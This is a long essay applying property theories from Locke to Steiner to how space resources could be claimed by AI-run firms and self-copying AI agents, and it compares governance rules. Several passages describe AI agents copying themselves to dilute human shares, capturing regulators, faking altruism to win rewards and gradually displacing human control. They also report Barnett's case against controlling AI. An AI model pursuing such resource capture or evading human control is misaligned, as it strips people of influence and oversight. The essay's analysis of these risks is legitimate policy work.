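The English philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that people can come to own parts of nature without anyone's permission. He held that God gave the world to everyone in common, but that each person owns their own body and therefore their own labour. Someone who gathers acorns joins their labour to them, which makes the acorns theirs and ends everyone else's right to them. Locke added that if gatherers had needed the consent of all mankind, they would have starved.

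Locke limits this right in two ways. A taker must leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition philosophers call the Lockean proviso. A man who drinks from a river injures nobody, because he leaves a whole river behind. People may also take only what they can use before it spoils. If the grass in an enclosed field rots on the ground, anyone else may take the field.

Locke's rule about spoiling would stop a firm from claiming asteroids that it left idle, but it would hardly restrain a firm that used them, because metal lasts. Locke lets people accumulate as many durable things as they like, and he uses this to justify large estates once people have agreed to use money. He thought few people would want a large estate without money, since a man with 10,000 acres of excellent land in the middle of America and nobody to sell to would let most of it go. But a mining firm that turns its ore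 into more machines has a use for every asteroid, even without buyers.

Locke also thought the proviso was easy to satisfy, because "No Mans Labour could subdue, or appropriate all". He even argued that enclosing land helps others, because if ten farmed acres yield as much as a hundred wild ones, the farmer in effect gives ninety acres to mankind. But that assumes the farmer stops at ten. A firm that started with ten acres and doubled its holdings every year would enclose the other ninety in a little over three years. Once machines remove the natural limit on labour, only the proviso keeps Locke's argument from justifying the capture of unowned resources.

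### When the supply runs out

The number of stars within reach is limited, and the philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), explains how a limited supply can undermine every claim, including the earliest. Suppose eleven agents each want one of ten stars.

1. The tenth agent takes the last star and leaves the eleventh with none, which breaks the proviso.
2. Since nobody may rightfully take the last star, the ninth agent leaves the tenth with no star that it may take. The ninth agent has broken the proviso too.
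3. The same reasoning applies to the eighth agent, and so on back to the first, which broke the proviso even though it left nine stars.

The argument would still apply to a billion stars, though it would take more steps, as long as claimants outnumbered the stars. AI agents that can copy themselves could always add another claimant.

Nozick thinks this argument moves too quickly, because a latecomer can lose either the chance to become an owner or the use of something they were previously free to use. If only the loss of use counts, the last taker may have done nothing wrong, and the argument then gives no reason to blame the earlier takers. Nozick adopts this weaker proviso, under which a taking is rightful if it leaves the people who can no longer use the thing no worse off. A taker who would otherwise harm them can make the taking rightful by compensating them. The general benefits of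 private property, such as more efficient production and more freedom to experiment, count in the taker's favour.

Nozick admits that the baseline for this comparison needs more work than he gives it. He thinks life without private property would be so poor that only a catastrophe could leave people worse off than that. By that standard, almost any capture of other stars would be fair. Nobody on Earth uses those stars or could travel to one, so a firm that took them all would change nothing for people except that the night sky would be darker.

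Nozick says that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if the other holes dried up through no fault of his. A firm whose collectors came between the Earth and the Sun would likewise not be entitled to charge whatever it liked for daylight. This would hold even if the firm had bought the collectors one at a time from other owners, because Nozick applies the proviso to the combined effect of takings and purchases.

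He expects such cases almost never to arise in a market, since anyone who buys up a scarce substance drives up the price of the rest. But this only makes buying harder. An unowned asteroid has no seller, so the last one may cost a firm little more to claim than the first.

Nozick's example that most resembles an asteroid is a substance that cures a disease. Somebody finds it in an out-of-the-way place and takes all of it. Others lose nothing at first, because they would not have found it yet. But they probably would have found it eventually, so the finder's right might have to weaken over time, for instance through limits on leaving the substance to heirs. Nozick suggests time limits on patents for a similar reason.

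If a firm reached the asteroids three years before anyone else, this reasoning might justify about three years of exclusive use. In an earlier example, a three-year head start permanently secured about 89 per cent of the available resources. Limits on inheritance would not affect an agent that never died, so the title would have to expire. Even then, the firm might already have turned the asteroid into machines before the next claimant arrived.

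Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, follows G. A. Cohen in objecting that Nozick's low baseline favours a "first grabber". Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms would each collect 1 unit a year from the asteroids if nobody owned them, while a single owner could collect 100. The first firm to arrive takes all the asteroids and pays the second firm 2 units a year. The second firm is better off than it would be without ownership, so the weaker proviso is satisfied. Yet if it had arrived first, it could have kept 98 units a year, and it is hard to see why arriving first should justify a gap that large.

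### Equal shares

In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but hold that natural resources belong to everyone in some equal sense. On their view, nobody gains full ownership of a resource by being the first to discover it or work on it. They describe four forms that equal ownership could take, which would have different consequences for the asteroid firm.

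| Form of equal ownership | What the firm could do |
|---|---|
| Everyone may use resources, but nobody may appropriate them | Mine the asteroid without claiming it |
| Everyone owns resources jointly | Take the asteroid if the group approves, for example by majority vote |
| Takers pay for what they claim | Take the asteroid and pay everyone an equal share of its competitive value |
| Takers leave others an equal opportunity | Take the asteroid if everyone else still has an equally valuable opportunity for a good life |

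*Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* treats joint ownership as implausible, because self-ownership seems to mean little if people need others' consent to use nature. This objection resembles Locke's point that gatherers would starve if they had to wait for everyone's consent. It is much weaker for asteroids, because nobody would starve while waiting for permission to use them.

Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, prefers that owners pay the value of their natural resources into a global fund. Everyone would receive an equal portion, either as a regular income or as a lump sum at the start of adult life. If an untouched asteroid would sell for $8 billion, each of 8 billion people would be due one dollar. A million such asteroids would bring each person $1 million at the same price, though the price would probably fall. Steiner regards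 the payment as redress owed by those who keep more than their share, rather than as charity.

Otsuka would instead divide resources so that everyone could reach the same level of welfare. A disabled person who needed more to live well would get more. By the same rule, an AI agent that needed very little would get a small share, and an agent with no welfare would have no claim. Otsuka would also stop people from leaving resources to heirs. The Mises Review quotes him as saying that people have only a "lifetime leasehold" on them. An asteroid held by a person would therefore become available again when that person died, but since an AI agent might never die, it could keep one forever.

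Nozick points out that believers in collective ownership must also explain where collective property rights come from. If they say the people of a region own its minerals, they must show why outsiders do not. A claim on behalf of everyone avoids this problem because it leaves no outsiders. The problem returns if people claim asteroids for humanity alone, since a person in Ohio has no closer connection to an asteroid than an AI that works on it.

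### What takers owe in rent

The American economist Henry George argued for payment on different grounds in *The Injustice of Private Property in Land*, a chapter of his 1879 book *Progress and Poverty*. He held that people own what they make because they own themselves. Since nobody made the land, nobody can own it, even by arriving first. He compared the first arrival to the first guest at a banquet, who has no right to turn back all the chairs and make the others bargain for food.

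George would still let the first comer use the land undisturbed and keep the value of any improvements. In return, the user would pay the community a rent equal to the land's advantage over the best land still unclaimed. A firm would therefore owe no rent on the first asteroid, because holding it gives no advantage while equally good ones are unclaimed. As unclaimed asteroids ran out, the firm would start to owe rent.

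Charging rent works well for sunlight because an orbit around the Sun lasts, so whoever keeps collectors in it can keep paying, but an asteroid gets used up. George treats a pen as its buyer's rightful property because the title passes down from the people who dug up and shaped the materials. By the same reasoning, a firm could turn an asteroid into machines while asteroids were worth nothing, and still own the machines after asteroids became scarce. A charge on removing material could prevent this, but officials would have to base it on a guess about future scarcity, since the current rent would be zero.

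Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights* combines the ideas of John Locke and Henry George to propose that people hold plots on the Moon temporarily and pay rent for them. It argues that it would be wrong to stop the few who can reach the Moon from owning any of it, but also wrong to let them shut everyone else out permanently.

### Ownership as a product of institutions

Locke and Nozick assume somebody could own an asteroid even if there were no courts or governments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership*, Thomas Hobbes and David Hume denied this. Hobbes thought a sovereign creates property, while Hume thought it comes from a convention by which people leave each other's possessions alone. On either view, the firm holds its asteroid but does not own it until shared rules make it the owner. Those rules could include a tax or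 a limit on holdings, and the firm could not object that they violated a right it already had.

According to the encyclopedia, people may still have good moral reasons to keep a convention stable. Jeremy Bentham, for example, thought taking property away was especially objectionable because people build their plans around it. Setting conditions before the firm launches would therefore be fairer than setting them after it has spent 20 years building on an asteroid.

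On Hume's view, a convention about possessions benefits those who could otherwise disturb each other. This is a drawback for people, because AI agents that nobody on Earth could disturb would gain little from including people in their convention.

Immanuel Kant's position lies between Locke's and Hume's. Taking something imposes a duty on everyone else to leave it alone, and Kant did not think one party could fully impose such a duty by itself. The taker's claim is provisional until a common legal order settles it fairly for everyone. Scholars disagree about how far a provisional claim binds others. On one reading, others must respect it unless they are willing to submit the dispute to a common authority, and the holder must be willing to do the same. An AI-run firm that agreed to accept a tribunal's decision would then have a better claim than a rival that simply attacked it. A firm that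 refused to answer to any tribunal could not rely on even a provisional claim.

### Whose labour a machine performs

Locke comes closest to discussing machine labour in his remarks about horses and servants. He writes that the grass his horse has bitten and the turf his servant has cut belong to him, because he counts their work as his own. If an AI is only a tool, it resembles the horse, and the ore it digs belongs to the firm that owns the AI.

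It is less obvious how much of this labour the firm's shareholders can count as theirs. Suppose they pay for one machine and do nothing after its launch, while it copies itself until a million machines are digging. If labour earns a title because hard work deserves a reward, their title is weak. Nozick raises a similar doubt about the cartoon characters in *Yellow Submarine*, who trail flowers behind them without effort.

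Labour might instead earn a title by making things more valuable, which a machine can do without toil. But this argument justifies a claim only to the added value. Nozick asks why the claim should extend to the whole object, and whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea gains the sea or just loses the juice. The shareholders may therefore deserve the value added by turning rock into a computer, but not the rock itself.

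Steiner holds that people own their labour unless they have contracted it away, which explains why things made by slaves do not rightfully belong to slave-owners. By the same reasoning, a firm that put an AI with the moral status of a person to work without its agreement would have no rightful title to the ore. The AI would have the claim to whatever its labour had earned, but it would still owe everyone else their share of the asteroid's natural value.

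Steiner also has to explain how anyone can own themselves, since parents make their children and makers normally own what they make. His answer is that parents use genetic information that no person made, so their rights over the child are limited and can end when the child becomes an adult. An AI developer could object that AI inherits nothing similar from nature, because people wrote its software and most of the text used to train it. Its chips and electricity come from natural resources, but so do a calculator's. Steiner's answer therefore fits children much better than AI.

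If a machine has neither an owner nor any moral status, its labour gives nobody a claim. Metal that such a machine dug from an unowned asteroid would still be unowned, even after a century of mining.

### Whether an AI can be a claimant

Vallentyne and colleagues describe agents, the beings who own themselves, as "self-directing beings with full moral standing". An AI that ran a mine for years without instructions would arguably be self-directing. It would be much harder to show that the AI has moral standing, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake.

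If AIs had this standing, a theory of equal ownership would have to count them as owners too. With 8 billion people and 792 billion copies of an AI, equal division would leave people with 1 per cent of the resources, even though no agent had taken more than its share. Equal ownership would protect people's share only if the number of claimants were limited or anyone who created a new claimant had to provide for it. Steiner would tax parents on the value of the genetic information they use in having a child, and similar reasoning could support a tax on creating AI claimants.

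Barnett argues that a future mostly under AI control need not be a loss. He distinguishes violent disempowerment, which he opposes, from a peaceful decline in people's share of wealth and power. He thinks people could grow richer with a smaller share, and cites landed aristocrats, who lost much of their influence during the Industrial Revolution. Many stayed rich because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

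Barnett argues on moral grounds that what a mind is made of should not determine its freedom. We let children grow up, pursue their own goals and become powerful, so he thinks we should allow the same to an AI with the relevant mental capacities. He imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and forcibly rewrite its preferences if it wants something harmless, such as collecting paperclips. Most people would be horrified, yet he thinks many plans for controlling AI follow the same logic. He accepts that society should extend freedoms to AIs gradually and restrict those that cause harm.

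This is a good argument against excluding AIs merely because they are machines. It does not show that an AI may take everything unowned, because no person may do that either. If someone's grown child fenced off the last free land in a village, the neighbours could complain whether the child was human or a machine. An AI with the rights of a person would also be subject to the proviso, or to whatever rule replaced it.

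### Replies to Barnett

Nobody knows whether AIs will have moral standing. Barnett points out that consciousness seems widespread among animals, which suggests it does something useful and could arise in machines that behave in similar ways. But a machine might behave that way without being conscious. Barnett also leans towards the theory that a being matters morally if it has meaningful preferences, whether or not it can feel pleasure or pain. More AIs would qualify under that theory, but many people would reject it.

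Denying rights to AI agents that matter morally could repeat the wrong of slavery on a larger scale, but giving the resources of space to machines that feel nothing could leave almost nobody to benefit from them. These risks are a reason to prefer claims that can expire or change over permanent ones, at least until people understand AI minds better.

Another objection is that AIs might have moral standing and still want things that most people would hate. Barnett expects their goals to be at least as varied and complex as human goals. But a complex mind can still be cruel, and copies of one system might spread the same goals across millions of stars, whereas children differ from their parents and from each other. Competition could also favour AIs that care mainly about expansion, as Hanson's model suggests. These are stronger reasons to limit how much any one kind of mind can own than to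 deny AIs property altogether, since people with objectionable values are allowed to own houses.

The people alive now might also complain that AIs had shut them out. The comparison with aristocrats hides part of this problem, because other groups overtook the aristocrats largely by earning wages and profits. Critics of Barnett doubt that AIs could do the same, since competition might push AI wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and people would start out with all the wealth. But an AI that could take asteroids would not need wages to become wealthy, so people could lose most of their influence over the future without having sold or agreed to anything.

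The seriousness of this complaint depends on what people had to begin with. For Nozick, they had only a chance to take the asteroids, and losing that chance does not wrong them. For Steiner, they had an equal claim to the asteroids, so the AIs owe them payment. George adds that even if everyone alive agreed to give up their rights to the land, they could not give up the rights of those born later. On George's reasoning, people today could not permanently sell the stars to AI agents. If the later claimants included AIs, people today could not permanently reserve the stars for humans either.

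## Ways to divide unclaimed resources before anyone takes them

Even if everyone has an equal claim to the asteroids, as Steiner thinks, people need a procedure for turning that claim into something they can use. They would have to agree on it before large-scale mining began, because a firm that already held most of the asteroids would have little reason to accept a new rule. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call for early work on a legal framework for property claims in space. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* explains that this is urgent because taking resources early could make a temporary technological lead permanent. An AI-run firm with such a lead would have no seat at treaty talks, so it would be bound only by rules that some government could enforce against it.

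### Waiting

The simplest rule is that nobody may take anything yet. Governments could forbid missions beyond the solar system until there is wide international agreement on how to divide the resources they would reach. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) suggests delaying probes so that people have time to decide what rules settlers must follow. It may even be best to wait until technology has nearly stopped improving, because people would then know which dangers the rules had to cover.

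Waiting would waste very little. A probe could reach at most about 16 billion light-years, and the expansion of the universe shrinks that distance by about one light-year every year. A year's delay therefore loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume, and a century's delay about one part in 50 million. The Sun has roughly 5 billion years left, so a century of uncollected sunlight is a similarly small loss. People who would die during that century might still object to waiting.

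The greater difficulty is making a moratorium last. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades before they lapsed, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Technology also makes cheating easier over time. If a few hours of the Sun's output could launch probes to every star in the galaxy, a single violation might be enough to claim them all. If defence were easier than attack, the violator could then keep them.

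A ban on leaving the solar system would also not stop one firm from collecting all the Sun's light, and that firm would be best able to break the ban. A moratorium would therefore have to cover large projects near the Sun too. But governments that want small mines and orbital data centres will not agree to stop all building in space, so they need a way to tell when a project has become large.

### Treaties that expire or start later

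Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions be explicitly temporary, ending unless their members renew them. It cites as a precedent Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which made other countries more willing to join because they were not accepting American terms permanently. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that.

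The rule that applies after a temporary treaty expires matters as much as the treaty's terms. If anyone could then take anything, the strongest member would only have to block renewal and wait, whereas a ban on new claims would give it a reason to negotiate. A country that expected its AI companies to lead would probably prefer unrestricted claims, and its rivals the ban.

Governments could also sign a treaty now that would take effect only under certain conditions, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Officials who thought this would never happen would expect to lose nothing by signing. Those who thought it likely would find a fair division easiest to accept now, before anyone knows who will be ahead.

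However, the trigger might leave too little time for negotiation. If the space economy doubled every year while the Earth's stayed the same size, it would grow from 1 per cent of the Earth's economy to 100 per cent in under seven years, and Intelsat's members took nine years to replace their interim agreements. Governments would therefore have to agree on the terms in advance and leave only the starting date open. If the space economy doubled every month, inspectors would have less than seven months to set up, even with the terms already agreed.

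An AI-run firm might also never appear to reach the threshold. If it turned nearly all its ore into more machines, it would sell very little, so the space economy would look tiny when measured by sales. Energy captured in space would be a better trigger. A treaty that started when this reached 1 per cent of current human energy use would come into force about 51 doublings of captured energy before anyone could complete a Dyson swarm. The treaty should also cover resources taken before it started, or it would encourage firms to rush to take them first.

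### Equal shares for every person

Governments could give everyone an equal share of unclaimed resources once they allow people to take them. If 10 billion people divided the Sun's output, each would have the right to about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 2,000 times what all of humanity uses now. An estimated 20 billion galaxies are within reach, which would give each person about two.

Hardly anyone could use such a share directly, because that would require building collectors or sending probes. Most people would hold a legal right and hire a firm to do the work. The rule would still prevent a firm from capturing an asteroid's resources by arriving first, because those resources would already belong to 10 billion people.

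Some people object that equal shares would give large parts of the universe to religious or political fanatics. Defenders reply that agreements to live and let live have worked better than wars over religion, and that settlers' beliefs would probably change within a few centuries anyway. But their historical evidence comes from communities without AI. A believer could instruct an AI to keep a community faithful forever, and other believers might copy the practice to prove their loyalty.

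Governments might find it easier to divide space among countries than among individuals, because governments negotiate treaties and each could decide how to use its own part. But this would give dictators an enforceable right to regions that might one day hold far more people than have ever lived. Dividing space among individuals would avoid this only if a dictator's subjects could hold their shares where the dictator could not reach them.

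### When a claimant copies itself

Suppose 10 billion people and one AI agent each have a right to an equal share of unclaimed resources. If the agent then makes 90 billion copies of itself, and each copy has the same right, there are about 100 billion claimants. Each person's share falls by about nine tenths, and the agent and its copies together have a right to about 90 per cent of the resources.

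Equal division is harder to sustain if digital minds can copy themselves, a problem that Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discuss in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* and that also applies to votes and welfare payments. People take about two decades to raise a new adult, but a digital mind could copy itself as fast as it could find computers to run on. A society therefore could not promise every mind an equal amount and let minds copy themselves freely without the amount shrinking.

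The number of copies an agent would make depends on their cost. If each original share were worth 100 times the cost of a copy, a single agent would do best by making 90 billion. Another copy would then get a share worth ten times its cost, but nine tenths of that value would come from the agent's existing copies, so the agent and its copies together would only break even. If many agents copied themselves in competition, they would continue until a share was worth no more than a copy cost to make. They would make 990 billion copies in total, at a cost of 99 per cent of the value of everything being divided.

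A cut-off date would prevent agents from gaining shares by copying themselves, because only those who existed on that date would receive shares. The date would have to be in the past, since agents would rush to copy themselves before any future date that governments announced. But a past date would exclude every child born after it, which George would not accept.

Governments could instead count an agent and all its copies as one claimant. The 90 billion copies would then share a single ten-billionth. But it's hard to say when a copy has become someone else. Two copies might have little in common after a thousand years at different stars, while an agent could train a new system that shared its goals but differed in every other detail. Supporters of this approach would treat forcing one's goals on offspring as a violation of the offspring's rights. That might protect a mind that already exists,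 but a developer who chooses a mind's goals before creating it isn't forcing them on anyone.

A simpler rule would make anyone who creates a claimant provide for it from their own share. Officials would not have to decide what counts as a copy, and an agent could not gain by making more copies of itself. But the rule would also apply to human families. If every couple had four children, and nobody received anything from outside the family, each person's share would halve every generation and fall to about a thousandth of its original size after ten. An agent that never died or copied itself would keep its whole share, so over a long enough period the rule would favour holders who do not reproduce.

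### Auctions with shared proceeds

Haddock's remedy for wasteful races is to sell titles early. An auction could do this, with everyone sharing the proceeds equally. People who do not want an asteroid would get cash, and the asteroid would go to someone who expects to use it well.

The price of a galaxy is hard to guess. If 20 billion galaxies together were worth as much as everything that people now own, each would sell for about $25,000, and a person of average wealth could afford two or three. At $250 each, the auction would raise $5 trillion, or $625 for each of 8 billion people. Those people or their descendants would probably come to see the sale as a swindle. A very low price would therefore also make the buyers' titles less secure, since whoever was in power a thousand years later might cancel the sale or shoot down the buyers' probes.

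Bidders who could wait would have a large advantage. Suppose a distant claim will pay $1 million in 1,000 years. A buyer who discounts the future by 3 per cent a year would value it at less than a millionth of a dollar today, while one who discounts it by 0.1 per cent would pay up to $368,000. Most people would be closer to the first buyer, but an AI agent with no fixed lifespan might be closer to the second, so it could buy nearly all the distant claims at prices every seller would think generous.

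An auction would keep the fastest claimants from capturing resources, but the richest or most patient could still do so. An AI agent that no human owner controlled might also take part, unless the authority checked who was behind each bid. Limiting how much each bidder could buy would face the same problem as other caps, since an agent could bid through a thousand firms.

### The scheme in AI 2040

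*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, combines several of these rules. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China track down nearly all AI chips, agree to develop AI at the same pace, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Other countries get access to AI and a share of the wealth it produces.

The two powers also limit AI-driven growth to special economic zones that both can inspect, to guard against one country outgrowing the other before anyone divides space. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start.

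An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe ways to divide the resources of space. Everyone receives a claim to about a ten-billionth of the reachable resources and may exchange it for assets on Earth. One option in the supplement is to make people wait before they can sell, though the project regards even this as somewhat paternalistic. Another is to release 10 per cent of resources immediately, 10 per cent after a century, 10 per cent after a millennium and so on. In the epilogue, 10 per cent of resources go to people who behaved altruistically.

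According to the project, the choice of rule would affect how people behaved before the division. If they expected resources to be divided by bargaining power, they would spend the most dangerous years of AI development trying to gain power instead of co-operating to reduce the risks. Equal claims would remove some of that motive, because taking over a company or an army would not increase a person's claim.

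The portion for altruists is intended as a reward for good behaviour, but it would be large enough to attract impostors. Suppose 10 billion people share 90 per cent of resources equally and 100 million recognised altruists share the other 10 per cent. Each altruist would receive about 12 times as much as anyone outside the group. If governments announced the reward in advance, people could learn what the judges looked for and imitate it, but a secret reward could not encourage anyone. An AI agent that behaved well in order to win the reward would be particularly hard to tell from a sincerely altruistic one.

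The scheme's political chances are hard to judge because the scenario assumes that American leaders make only good decisions. Alexander reports that the project moved the space material out of the main text for fear that auctions of galaxies would put off readers in Washington.

### The case against tradable claims

The epilogue accepts that trading would leave the wealthy in control of much of space and others in a permanent underclass, though a rich one by 2026 standards. In July 2026, a critic who otherwise admired the plan argued that nobody should consider this outcome tolerable.

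The critic's main reason is that space resources may be unlike other luxuries. A second mansion adds little to the first, but a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. If a future mind's lifespan depends on its energy supply, someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times longer than someone with one. The poorer person would still live an extremely long time, but how long would depend on how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AGI arrived.

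Even before AGI arrives, people who expect to keep whatever they hold when it does have reason to take reckless risks and to oppose safety measures that delay their reward. Others add that large fortunes tend to grow through politics, since their owners can pay for laws that favour them.

The critic cites Russia's privatisation in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave ordinary Russians vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. The epilogue's arrangement is similar, since it also gives many people a share and lets them sell it freely.

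The comparison with Russia is weaker than it looks, because many Russians were poor and needed money at once. In the AI 2040 scenario, each person receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. People with that income would not need to sell their claims to galaxies to meet basic needs. Sceptics of the critique also doubt that buyers could afford many claims, because claims to the entire reachable universe would be worth more than all the money on Earth.

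Both replies are about how quickly people would sell, but permanent claims could be sold over many centuries. If 1 per cent of the remaining original holders sold each year and none bought back in, 63 per cent of the claims would have been sold after a century and over 99 per cent after five centuries. Buyers could also use earnings from their first galaxies to buy more. A waiting period of 50 years would delay this process by 50 years without changing the outcome. It would help mainly by giving people time to learn what their claims were worth.

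The buyers in the scenario are wealthy people, but an AI agent that could own property, or an AI-run firm with a human owner, could keep buying claims for centuries.

### Shares that nobody can sell

To prevent such purchases, the critic proposes inalienable shares, which their owners could use but not sell, pledge as security for a loan or lease for a thousand years. The law already treats some things this way. Most countries ban the sale of organs, Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits, and spendthrift trusts stop beneficiaries from selling their future payments.

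The rule blocks some trades that would benefit both sides. A person who doesn't care about distant galaxies might gladly trade one for a better life on Earth. The critic answers that the law also stops people from willingly selling themselves into slavery, because they would be selling their own future. This argument is persuasive for the energy a person needs to stay alive, but less so for a second galaxy if the owner could not use up the first in a trillion years.

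Another worry is that resources would lie idle if their owners could not sell them to someone more capable. The critic expects nearly everyone to find a use for their share, even if only by having it mined and the output sent home. Mining it would probably require a firm with self-replicating machines. If only one such firm existed, it could demand 99 per cent of the metal as its fee, even though everyone would still legally own their share.

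In Lueck's distinction between a stock and a flow, an inalienable share protects the stock, but an AI-run firm may need only the flow. To stop capture, the law would also have to limit how much output owners could sign away, for how long and to whom. A ten-year limit on service contracts would let owners change firms, but only if a competitor existed and the first firm agreed to leave.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens to a share when its owner dies. If shares passed to heirs, people without children would need another rule, and some families would collect many shares. If shares returned to a common pool, newborn children could receive them, which would partly meet the needs of later generations. But a share held by an AI agent would never return to the pool, because the agent would not die.

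### Releasing resources in stages

Staged release limits the damage from a bad first division by leaving most of space to be divided later. In the earlier example, a country has 90 per cent of world output during a temporary lead and 25 per cent once others have copied its technology. The numbers would be the same for an AI-run firm. Suppose an authority releases 10 per cent of space resources at each of ten dates, and the lead lasts only for the first.

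| How the authority divides resources | Leader's final share |
|---|---|
| All at the first date, in proportion to output | 90% |
| 10% at each date, in proportion to output on Earth | 31.5% |
| 10% at each date, in proportion to space resources already held | 90% |
| First 10% in proportion to output on Earth, the rest equally among other people | 9% |

The second row is less encouraging than it looks because it counts only output on Earth. In the same example, the solar system was worth 10,000 times everything on Earth, so the first release, at 10 per cent of the total, would be worth 1,000 Earths. The leader would get 900 of them, and might then be strong enough to ignore the second date, whatever its share of output on Earth. The first release would have to be at most 0.01 per cent of the total to be worth no more than the Earth.

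If resources were released after a day, a century and a millennium, and each later interval were about ten times as long as the one before, the tenth release would come after 10 billion years. By then, the expansion of the universe would have put many galaxies out of reach, so the last releases would be worth much less than the first. Ten releases a century apart would finish in 900 years with almost nothing lost, but they would leave less time to learn from mistakes.

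The critic of the AI 2040 scheme suggests dividing space by distance instead. Governments would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell, also 1,000 light-years thick, to a future competition or civic process. The first allocation would cover about 1/2,500 of the area of the galaxy's disc. A probe near the speed of light takes 1,000 years to cross a shell, so one decision every millennium would keep pace with the fastest settlers. Allocating the whole reachable universe would take about 16 million decisions.

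The first division would matter more than its small size suggests, because the area within 1,000 light-years includes the Sun and every other place from which probes could soon leave. Those who held it would control access to the next shell. They could also use its resources to become more capable before the next competition, and the critic accepts that the organisers would have to adjust for this. The organisers would also have to stop settlers at the boundary, perhaps by sending a supervising AI with every probe.

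Copying would be a problem at every stage. An agent could accept a single share in the first round and make 90 billion copies of itself before the second. Governments could use the gaps between rounds to repair a rule that copying had broken, provided that human voters still outnumbered the copies by then.

### Charging holders rent

Under a rent rule, a public body would keep ownership of a resource and let others use it for a fixed term. For example, it might auction the use of an orbit for solar collectors to whoever offered the highest yearly payment, then hold another auction after 20 years. The payments would be divided equally among everyone, as under Steiner's global fund.

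By the second auction, though, the first tenant would have collectors, machines and perhaps a factory in place. A rival would have to replace all of that, so the tenant might be the only serious bidder.

A self-assessed tax would put more pressure on a current holder. Each holder names a price for its holding, pays a percentage of that price in tax each year, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. At 5 per cent, a firm that valued its asteroid at $1 billion would pay $50 million a year. If it named a lower price to save tax, a rival could buy the asteroid at that price. But the rule also forces small holders to sell to a firm that can outbid everyone else, so an AI-run firm that grew faster than the rest could use it to buy them all out.

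A tax that rose with the size of a holding would limit capture more directly. *Dos Capital* lists conditions under which inequality would grow without bound, including high returns on capital, machines that can replace all labour, little progressive redistribution and respect for property at any scale. The tax would change the condition on redistribution. If an AI-run firm's holdings grew by 10 per cent a year and everyone else's by 5 per cent, a yearly tax of about 4.5 per cent on the firm's holdings would stop its share from rising.

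Many people, including the AI Futures Project and its critic, think large-scale redistribution is politically impossible. Others expect opinion to change once AI does most of the work. People often defend inequality as a reward for effort, or because they hope to become rich themselves, and neither reason would make much sense if no human could earn a fortune by working. Voters might then support a tax on AI-run firms, but it would help only if the firms were not yet too powerful to be forced to pay it.

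### Managing space as common heritage

An international authority could instead manage space resources for everyone, as the International Seabed Authority does with deep-sea minerals, and collect some of the miners' proceeds. This would turn open access into a managed commons.

The seabed rule that requires a miner to propose two sites would work well for asteroids. The authority chooses which site to reserve, so a firm that proposed one rich asteroid and one worthless one would risk losing the rich one, which gives it reason to propose two of similar value. A firm with a three-year head start could take at most half of what it found, compared with the 89 per cent that the same lead gave a firm in the earlier race. The reserved half would remain open to latecomers if the authority could keep the firm's machines off it.

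Countries that expect to lead have so far refused such arrangements, including the Moon Agreement. A Guardian editorial describes Russia and China as defending space as common property against Western claims, but neither has joined the agreement. The editorial also mentions proposals modelled on Antarctica, where governments set aside their territorial claims in 1959 and later banned mining, all while nobody could profit from Antarctic minerals. There is still no viable business model for mining resources in space and bringing them back to Earth, so governments have a similar opportunity now.

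An authority that controlled everything would be worth capturing. If AI agents advised its officials, drafted its rules and ran the firms it licensed, they could direct resources to themselves without owning any. Members could reduce this risk by giving the authority a short term and few powers, but a weak authority would have trouble stopping a firm that ignored it.

### How the rules compare

Combining the rules would offset some of their weaknesses. A conditional treaty could begin with a moratorium, then release a very small part of the solar system in inalienable shares and charge rent to the firms that worked them. The comparison in the table holds only if governments can enforce each rule, and enforcement becomes much harder once probes have left for other stars.

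| Rule | Protection against capture | Waste | Ease of revision | Political prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Strong if nobody cheats and it covers the solar system | Very low for a century or so | High until the first probe leaves | Easy to accept before probes exist, hard to maintain |
| Temporary or conditional treaty | Depends on the terms and on what follows expiry | Low, unless firms rush to beat the start | High | Fairly good while nobody knows who will lead |
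| Equal, tradable shares | Weak over centuries, and none if copies count | Low, unless agents compete to make copies | Low after people have sold | Broad appeal, and acceptable to the wealthy |
| Equal, inalienable shares | Good for ownership, weaker for control of output | Some resources may lie idle | Moderate, as the original owners still hold them | Appealing to most people, but not to buyers |
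| Auction with shared proceeds | Weak against rich or patient bidders | Low | Low, since buyers will want their money back | Familiar, but a low price would look like a swindle |
| Staged release | Good if the first stage is tiny and later ones ignore wealth | Low over centuries, high over billions of years | High for whatever remains | Moderate, since today's leaders must wait |
| Rent or rising tax | Good while the holder can't refuse to pay | Low if officials set it well | High | Poor now, perhaps better once AI does most work |
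| Common heritage | Good if the authority stays independent | Reserved sites may lie idle | Moderate, as members must agree | Poor, because the leading space powers have stayed out |

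## Enforcing claims when the claimant is light-years away

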